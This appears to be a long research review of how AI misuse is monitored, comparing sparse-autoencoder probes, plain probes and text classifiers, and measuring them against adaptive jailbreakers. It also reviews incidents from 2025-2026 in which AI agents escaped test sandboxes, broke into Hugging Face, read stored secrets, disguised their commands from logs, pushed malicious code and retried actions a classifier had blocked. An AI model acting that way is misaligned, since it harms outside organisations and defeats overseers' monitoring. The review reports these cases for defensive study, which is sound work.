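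| GPT-5 Mini as a judge | Comparable accuracy, about 10 times cheaper |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge | Comparable accuracy, about 500 times cheaper |
| Plain and attention probes on the same activations | Higher recall on real messages |
| DeBERTa, a small text model fine-tuned for the task | Equal recall for exact matches, lower for partial matches |

Much of the jump from 51% to 96% may reflect training, because the feature probe had training examples for this task and the prompted Llama model didn't. A plain probe would have had the same advantage, so the jump isn't evidence for SAEs in particular. The savings over the larger judges come mainly from using a small model, and Goodfire notes that they apply to plain probes too. The SAE adds about 270 million operations per token, less than 2% of what the full Llama model needs.

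Rakuten cared most about missed details, but an F1 of 96% also doesn't show exactly how many were missed. Recall could be anywhere from 92% to 100%, depending on precision.

DeBERTa is the most awkward comparison for Goodfire, because it is considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and did at least as well on recall. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company already running the Llama model can add probes at almost no extra cost and without changing its existing detectors. This advantage, which plain probes share, would be useful after an incident, when a team needs to detect a new kind of failure quickly and can't risk breaking its other monitors.

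### Why most studies favour plain probes

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that their feature probes beat plain ones, because broader studies had found little benefit. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification tasks using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they tried several kinds of classifier and kept the one that did best on validation data. Adding feature probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. This method selected a feature probe for 14 tasks, but those selections didn't improve test performance on average. Feature probes also gave no average gain when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than plain probes when some labels were wrong.

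How often feature probes beat plain probes depends heavily on how good the plain probes are. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the feature probe did better on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised that to 19.6%. When the researchers also let the plain probes combine tokens, by adding an attention probe, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared when they found stronger baselines.

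This may also explain part of Tillman and Mossing's more favourable finding. On a version of ChatGPT-4o, their feature probes outperformed plain probes on most tasks when the training and test data were alike, but the plain probes read only the last token. In two of four tests on a different kind of data, feature probes generalised worse than plain probes that were equally accurate on familiar data. This was clearest when the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages. Tillman and Mossing also report anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned text model matched or slightly beat their best methods on moderation.

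The most relevant negative result for incident response is from Smith and colleagues, who trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on jailbreaks absent from the training data. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Probes using about 20 SAE features did nearly as well on familiar attacks but noticeably worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

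The researchers then trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Its score dropped by less than 0.003 on familiar test prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new jailbreaks. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar attacks, which a monitor is already most likely to miss.

Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results, though it still recommends SAEs for exploring data. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to decompose whole models into readable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes the change to pressing safety needs, including monitoring and root-cause analysis, rather than to a failure of SAEs.

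### Goodfire's explanations

Goodfire offers four possible reasons why its result differs, and has tested two of them in part.

On synthetic test data, Goodfire's feature probes beat plain probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. Language may not be the only cause of this difference, because Goodfire used different SAEs for the three settings and a different version of Llama for Japanese. Goodfire also describes earlier work as English-only, but Tillman and Mossing had trained probes on English and tested them on non-English text. Goodfire instead trained on both English and Japanese from the start. Features may help a probe learn from Japanese examples without helping an English-trained probe handle Japanese.

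Another possible explanation is the large shift from synthetic to real data. Goodfire tested on synthetic messages, on a mixture made to resemble production data more closely, and on real messages. Feature probes held up considerably better across that shift. But the real messages differed in format, length and the mix of personal details, so it's hard to tell which difference favored the feature probes. Bricken and colleagues' experiment also counts against this explanation. They too trained on synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better than features on prompts written by people. Features did better on a synthetic set translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90.

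Goodfire also suggests that its SAE benefited from being small, with 8 features for every number in the activation instead of the more usual 32, but it hasn't tested this separately. In its Japanese experiment, which used the larger ratio, the feature probe still did better, although only on data resembling the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made little difference under ordinary conditions, and their smallest SAE had half as many features as Goodfire's. They used a much larger SAE for their tests on shifted data, so size could still matter there.

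The remaining explanation, also untested, is that Rakuten's monitor labels individual tokens, while most earlier studies classified whole prompts. A single feature may well be better at detecting a phone number than harmful intent, because intent can depend on an entire conversation.

The choice of classifier may also matter. Goodfire's best classifiers for both kinds of probe were built from decision trees, which usually split on one number at a time. That suits SAE features, where one number can represent one concept, but not raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. Bricken and colleagues found that decision trees worked better on features than on raw activations. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, so the choice of classifier probably isn't the whole explanation.

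A developer choosing a monitor for harmful requests should therefore start with a good plain probe. Rakuten's result is a reason to test sparse autoencoder features too when the target is a short, concrete piece of text.

### Missing, split and mislabelled features

An SAE may have no feature for the failure that responders care about. Smith and colleagues suggest this as one reason their feature probes struggled to detect harmful intent. Making the SAE bigger is an inefficient remedy. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues matched the performance of plain probes by also giving the classifier the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. That part has no labels, so the alarm again depends partly on information a reviewer can't interpret.

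A larger SAE can also split one broad concept into several narrow features. If an SAE has separate features for requests about nerve agents in English and in French, a responder who counts affected conversations using only the English feature will miss the French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found a language-specific feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

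Wrong labels could misdirect an investigation. Another feature in the same study identified Italian places and subjects almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who saw that label on an alarm might start looking for a leak of academic data.

An SAE's average label score can be high even when the features reviewers see most often are poorly labeled. For example, 99 features might have excellent labels but rarely be active, while one that is hard to label is active on most tokens. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active. Showing reviewers the highlighted passages next to the label would also help them notice when the two don't match.

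### Reading neurons directly

Some researchers now think the SAE may be unnecessary. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the activation. Anthropic (2023) switched from neurons to SAE features because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. But neurons are part of the model, so reading them requires no second network and avoids the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activation.

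In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the activation as well as what triggers them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its automatic label, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John, so using neurons doesn't solve the labelling problem.

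Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that most neurons are understandable without an SAE. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used written descriptions to predict whether neurons in one Qwen model would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Random text is an easy comparison, whereas a monitor for weapons requests has to distinguish them from ordinary chemistry questions, which are much more similar.

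A responder trying to explain one alarm may also have far more neurons to examine in a large model than in a small one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

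Researchers have begun testing neurons for monitoring. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) evaluates a detector built on "safety neurons" on seven public safety datasets. These neurons are individual numbers in the activations, selected using probes trained on labelled data. The paper therefore comes closer to evaluating an elaborate probe than to testing whether readable neurons can replace probes.

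Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open-weight models by their descriptions and by the text that activates them, without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This could make neurons useful in the first hours after a new kind of failure, when responders can describe the problem but have too few examples to train a probe.

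## How the monitors hold up against attackers who adapt

Most of the accuracy figures for probes and text classifiers come from fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker can change a failed attempt and try again, so a monitor that catches almost every attack in a test set may still fail against a persistent attacker.

Two detailed studies got seemingly opposite results, in large part because the teams attacked different systems and defined success differently. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system, which combines a probe with a text classifier, and found one serious weakness. The probe Google selected, used alone, missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to look innocent.

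### Why a fixed test set overstates security

When Anthropic tested its probe alone, about 1.4% of recorded attacks got through. The people who wrote those attacks weren't responding to that probe, and each attack got only one try. If every new attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have this chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

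Real attempts aren't independent. Small variations on a failed attack tend to fail too, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who works out what the monitor responds to can do much better than one guessing at random.

Testing a classifier in isolation also leaves out the software around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in their infrastructure could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can fail if the server doesn't send it part of the conversation. They recommend regular red-teaming by people, because a team that relies only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit its classifier to a limited set of test cases.

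### Measuring resistance

Anthropic's red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most of the harmful questions in a subject area. Each campaign used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the company paid more for techniques that got the model to answer more of them.

To grade an answer, Anthropic got answers from a model without safeguards and turned them into a checklist of key information. A language model then checked the red-teamer's answer against the list. The answer was a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer. A technique that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

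Measuring detail matters because disguises that get past a monitor often make the model's answers worse too. A measure that counted every reply that got through would score a garbled answer the same as a usable one. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

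The main measure of resistance is the discovery rate:

discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts made

Anthropic counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, since some people may have used the free access for things other than red-teaming. It also recorded how many hours red-teamers spent finding each vulnerability. That figure depends more on the size of the campaign, because someone is likely to succeed sooner when more people are trying.

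### Anthropic's four campaigns

Anthropic red-teamed four systems, only the last of which includes a probe:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Techniques that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
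| Production cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one discovery. If the system were as weak as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The campaign is therefore good evidence that serious weaknesses are hard to find, but only weak evidence that the production system is harder to break than its predecessors.

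The time to discovery has the same problem. The one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery on every other system took less time, but the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. In the cascade without a probe, the average discovery took 33 hours.

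The campaigns also differed in other ways. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old ones to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It cut the rewards for techniques that got answers to only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting them. The four systems guarded three different Claude models.

### How much credit the probe deserves

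The red-teamers attacked the whole production system. A successful attack had to get past the probe, the text classifier and Claude Sonnet 4.5's own training to refuse, so the result reflects all three defenses combined. Anthropic didn't run a red-teaming campaign against the probe alone.

The campaign does provide some evidence about the probe, though. The text classifier reads only what the probe escalates, so an attacker who kept the probe's score low enough would never face the classifier. If that were easy, red-teamers would probably have found more than one way to do it. But the production probe can have a low threshold because it only escalates exchanges. A probe that blocked exchanges by itself would need a much higher threshold to avoid refusing too many harmless requests, and attackers could stay below it more easily.

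The bounty programme may also have missed attacks that stronger teams could find. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the cascade of two text classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In a separate campaign, participants made about a third as many attempts on the production system, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is not strong evidence that none exists.

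*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a study of defences for small open models, tested probes alone against attackers who could see the probes' scores. Attackers can manipulate activations because activations depend on the text they write. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack in two of the tests. When the researchers picked the version of each attack with the lowest probe score out of 21, the probe caught 65%, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. A more specialised probe on a Mistral model caught none of the adaptive attacks.

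In another of these tests, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless conversation, so its perfect catch rate was meaningless. The figures show how much an attacker can gain from seeing the probe's score. They don't predict how Anthropic's probe would do alone, because the probes tested are much simpler and someone attacking Claude normally sees only whether a reply was blocked.

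### The Gemini results

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on two sets of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. For the first set, they applied existing jailbreaks to harmful requests, which gave 17,108 test prompts. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as part of a narrative, which gave 431. A language model checked that the answers to the rewritten prompts were still harmful, since rewriting can make a harmful request harmless.

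| Monitor | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42% |
| Same design with a plain maximum at run time | 3.6% | 23% |
| Attention probe | 2.4% | 43% |
| Mean linear probe | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 34% |

The selected probe does far better than Flash on existing jailbreaks, but it misses twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash does. Testing only on a fixed set of attacks can therefore mislead a developer even about which monitor is better.

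The threshold affects these results too. Under the team's earlier weighting, which put less emphasis on missed attacks, the selected design missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. At the other extreme, one probe missed only 4% but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

Although Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive, the final prompts came from a single round of rewriting. In an earlier version, the attacking model had ten turns, and after each one it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. Across 100 requests, this worked less well than making ten fresh first attempts. If M of 20 first attempts on a request succeed, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

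1 − (1 − M/20)¹⁰

That is already 65% with M = 2. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised its single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. A stronger attacker might succeed more often, so the probe's 42% miss rate isn't a worst case.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They suspect some of the apparent misses are labelling errors, but still consider all their monitors far from robust.

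### Why the two studies look so different

The tests differ most in what counts as a success. If a technique gets harmful answers to two questions out of eight, Google's test would record two missed attacks, while Anthropic's would record no high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic's denominator also includes every failed draft that a red-teamer submitted. Google's check for harmful answers should have removed many attempts that would have failed.

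A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much this choice can matter. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The jailbreak would not have counted in a search for universal ones. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users until 1 July.

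The defences differed too. Google tested probes that read only prompts and had no second stage. Anthropic's system also monitors the reply, which helps because a disguised request often becomes easier to recognise once the model starts answering it. Anthropic's attackers were people competing for money, while Google's was a language model rewriting one request at a time. That should have made Anthropic's test harder, so the type of attacker probably doesn't explain why its system did better.

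The subject matter probably helped Anthropic. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, but security professionals ask about attacks every day, so a cyber monitor can't be as strict. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the red-team lead at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but was much easier to jailbreak for other harms. He attributed improvements in safeguards to targeted investment by companies rather than to more capable models. Biology may be better protected partly because developers have put more effort into it.

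### Tests by outside groups

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four leading models under the same conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. If a share p of the attacks in a toolkit are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tries them at random needs 1/p attempts on average and pays for each one.

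*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports testing 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated a statistical lower bound of $14,000 on the cost of finding one this way. Expert attackers could do better, and for some models expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

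The tests covered cyberattacks as well as weapons, and Fable 5's cyber safeguard includes an activation probe. This suggests a system with a probe can resist known techniques even in a difficult subject. But FAR.AI attacked complete systems, so its results don't show how much of the resistance came from the probe rather than the text classifier or the model's own refusals. Fable 5 also had an unusually wide safety margin, and the dollar figure doesn't account for the harmless requests Fable 5 blocked. Google has also put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, but it's unclear whether they protected the version FAR.AI tested.

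Government teams have found weaknesses that public bounty programmes may miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave testers from AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, unprotected models, internal documents and live classifier scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks in earlier classifiers, including one that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. They also built a system that improved a weaker jailbreak step by step until it was universal. Given that result, developers shouldn't be much reassured that Google's attacking model gained nothing from similar feedback.

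AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also reports that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. These results cover whole systems, with or without probes, but they make it unwise to assume any monitor is unbreakable.

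### Failed attempts as warnings

A monitor that attackers can evade may still give responders time. If it independently flags each failed attempt with just a 5% probability, an attacker who needs 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of raising no alarm. A response team that groups alarms by account could notice the pattern and suspend the account before the attacker succeeds.

Detecting attackers by their failed attempts works less well if they spread the attempts over many accounts or practise on another model. It also protects only against people who have to discover the jailbreak themselves. Once a working technique is public, others can copy it without failing first, and the monitor may raise no alarm. Responders then depend on other sources, such as reports from users or outside researchers.

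## How recent failures were detected

In the best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, the alarm came from users, ordinary security software or a search of old transcripts. None of the published accounts mentions an alarm from an activation monitor.

| Failure | What raised the alarm | Time from start to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback | About three days |
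| Three serving faults at Anthropic, August 2025 | User complaints | About three weeks for the earliest fault |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's security monitoring | Less than a week |
| The same break-in, detected by OpenAI | Unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems | 11 days after the agents reached the internet |
| Agents attacking real targets in AISI's tests, July 2026 | Unusual data transfers | Up to three days |
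| Claude models entering real systems in tests, 2026 | Searches of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, seven months for the fourth |

This doesn't show that activation monitors would have missed these failures. The 2026 incidents all happened during tests of hacking ability, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests in the companies' products.

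### Complaints from users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By OpenAI's account, the company watched user feedback for two days, changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good.

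A probe might have detected the change sooner. A developer could train one to recognise flattery, then compare its average score on live traffic before and after each update. But the average might also change because the probe no longer fits the updated model. A text classifier run on a sample of replies would avoid that problem, and would probably have been enough here, since the flattery was obvious in the text.

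Anthropic's serving faults took longer to notice. The first began on 5 August 2025 and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the company couldn't distinguish early complaints from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only in late August, when the complaints persisted and became more frequent. Its routine evaluations hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

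### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's security software raised several alarms about its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could download approved software through an internal server called Artifactory, and they found flaws in it that let them out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

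- **27 June:** A security tool detects a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services respond. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** Another alert follows after the agents' traffic knocks Artifactory offline. Responders discover that the agents have gained administrator control. They rebuild the server, and hacking tests resume on 7 July.
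- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server.
- **11 July:** Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server.
- **19 July:** A security tool flags unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems, which control who can access what. Responders begin stopping the test about five and a half hours later.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in.

In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent using the message system and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's main weakness before the break-in was therefore triage. In June its responders knew which test was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing, and they let it continue. A more accurate monitor would have helped only if someone had acted on its alarms.

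The alarm on 19 July came from later activity on OpenAI's own systems, not from the break-in, which had ended six days earlier. While responders were still investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response.

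Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a system in which language models search security logs for real threats among routine activity. Several signals together pointed to an intrusion, though the company didn't yet know whose model was responsible. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its first response was slower than it wanted.

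Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later account, in which responders reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. This kind of false alarm is unusually harmful because a misuse monitor can slow the response to a real incident. Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance.

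OpenAI has since tried other monitors on records from the incident. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company also reports that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Its technical report gives no false positive rates for these monitors and doesn't mention any that reads activations. OpenAI has also changed its rules for responders, which may matter as much as the new monitor given what happened in June. Responders are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

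METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the command that ran differed from the one that appeared to run. OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR did not check OpenAI's claims about monitoring. If METR's finding is right, a text classifier that relies on transcripts could be reading a false record. An activation monitor might still respond while the agent was planning the disguise, but neither investigation tested one.

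### Unusual traffic at AISI

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI detected its incident indirectly, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run of the evaluation within an hour of the alert.

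By then the harmful behaviour had been going on since 25 July. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempt failed because a project maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

The use of Tor was suspicious, but a connection to an outside site alone was not, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. An agent that had found a less conspicuous way around GitHub's restrictions might have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that a real-time monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one.

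### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start checking, two days later, whether Claude had reached the internet during Anthropic's own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the day after it started checking. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves hacking into a practice network to find hidden information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude got into the systems of real organisations.

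The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. In contrast, security systems at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed a malicious package less than an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded it, although 15 systems had already installed it.

Anthropic could find the three incidents in a day once it looked, so the delay was long because it had not looked earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had put more effort into monitoring the AI agents its own staff used.

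The July search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the search relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR. The error was in choosing which transcripts to search, so a more accurate classifier run on the same 141,000 transcripts would also have missed the incident.

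Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved seven test runs, because one happened in four separate runs. That is about one in every 69 million runs searched. A monitor with a false positive rate of one in a million would raise about 480 false alarms over the same search, so even an excellent monitor would need a second stage or a good deal of human review.

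Finding the four known cases again is also weak evidence that no others remain. A search with only a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, if each detection is independent. The detection rate may well be much higher, but Anthropic designed the search after studying these incidents, so it was more likely to find them than unfamiliar ones.

Without stored activations, using a probe for this search would have required Anthropic to run a model over all 481 million transcripts again. Searching the text for IP addresses takes far less compute. A probe would make more sense for the 9.2 million escalated transcripts, which Anthropic had to run through a model anyway.

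### Replaying the monitors

Claude's test runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a live alarm could have given people time to intervene. Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package at about its 67th action and published it at about its 1,400th, out of 1,881. Assuming the actions were evenly spaced, someone alerted at the 67th would have had about seven hours to stop the upload, even if the run took only ten hours.

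To see which monitors would have raised such an alarm, Anthropic replayed several on the transcripts of the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores from the cyber classifiers, actions only | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
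| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | Probably missed | Not reported |

The first row gives the only published result for an activation monitor on any of these incidents. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The one for Fable 5 combines a probe with a text classifier. All three classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore also collected probe scores for Claude's actions alone. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. Since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session in a public product, Anthropic concludes that the safeguards would have blocked all three attacks.

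Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, uses a classifier to check each action an agent proposes. If an action breaks a rule, the classifier blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. When Anthropic re-ran the models from the point of a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. These experiments were too limited to show how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got past the classifier.

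Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, blocking only 7% of actions. Auto mode is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag work, and Anthropic suggests that this attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. Three blocks in a row trigger a message asking the user to approve the action, but at that block rate this may seldom have happened, and the message would help only if someone was there to read it.

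The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, is a Claude Opus 4.8 model prompted to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, followed by a second filter. Mythos 5's chain of thought kept describing the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the messages, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

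But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor worse on the internal research model, where the monitor flagged the incident because the model's reasoning described the harm. The actions and results alone didn't trigger it. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything either version flags, although this would increase the cost and the number of false alarms.

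It's unclear whether a probe is harder to mislead in this way. The model's earlier reasoning affects its activations, so a long argument that everything is simulated could lower a probe's score too. The high flag rate on Mythos 5's actions suggests that the argument didn't stop the cyber probes from detecting hacking, which is easier than detecting harm to a real organisation.

Anthropic also tested its new live monitors. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, they block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that they catch this behaviour reliably, but it gives no rates and doesn't say whether they read text, activations or both. The new monitors had an advantage over the older ones because Anthropic built them in response to these incidents.

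### What the probe scores can't show

The cyber probes responded to offensive hacking, which was the assigned task. They flagged many turns in each transcript before the model had reached the internet, so an ordinary, isolated capture-the-flag run would likely trigger them too. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in its hacking tests. If it had run them in alert-only mode, responders might have received alarms from most of the 141,006 runs, with no way to tell from the scores which few had reached real systems.

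The probes would be just as hard to use within a single run. Flagging 40% of Mythos 5's actions would produce about 750 alarms, and a responder would still have to work out which of them involved a real target. The responder could determine that more directly from a network log showing a connection to a public address.

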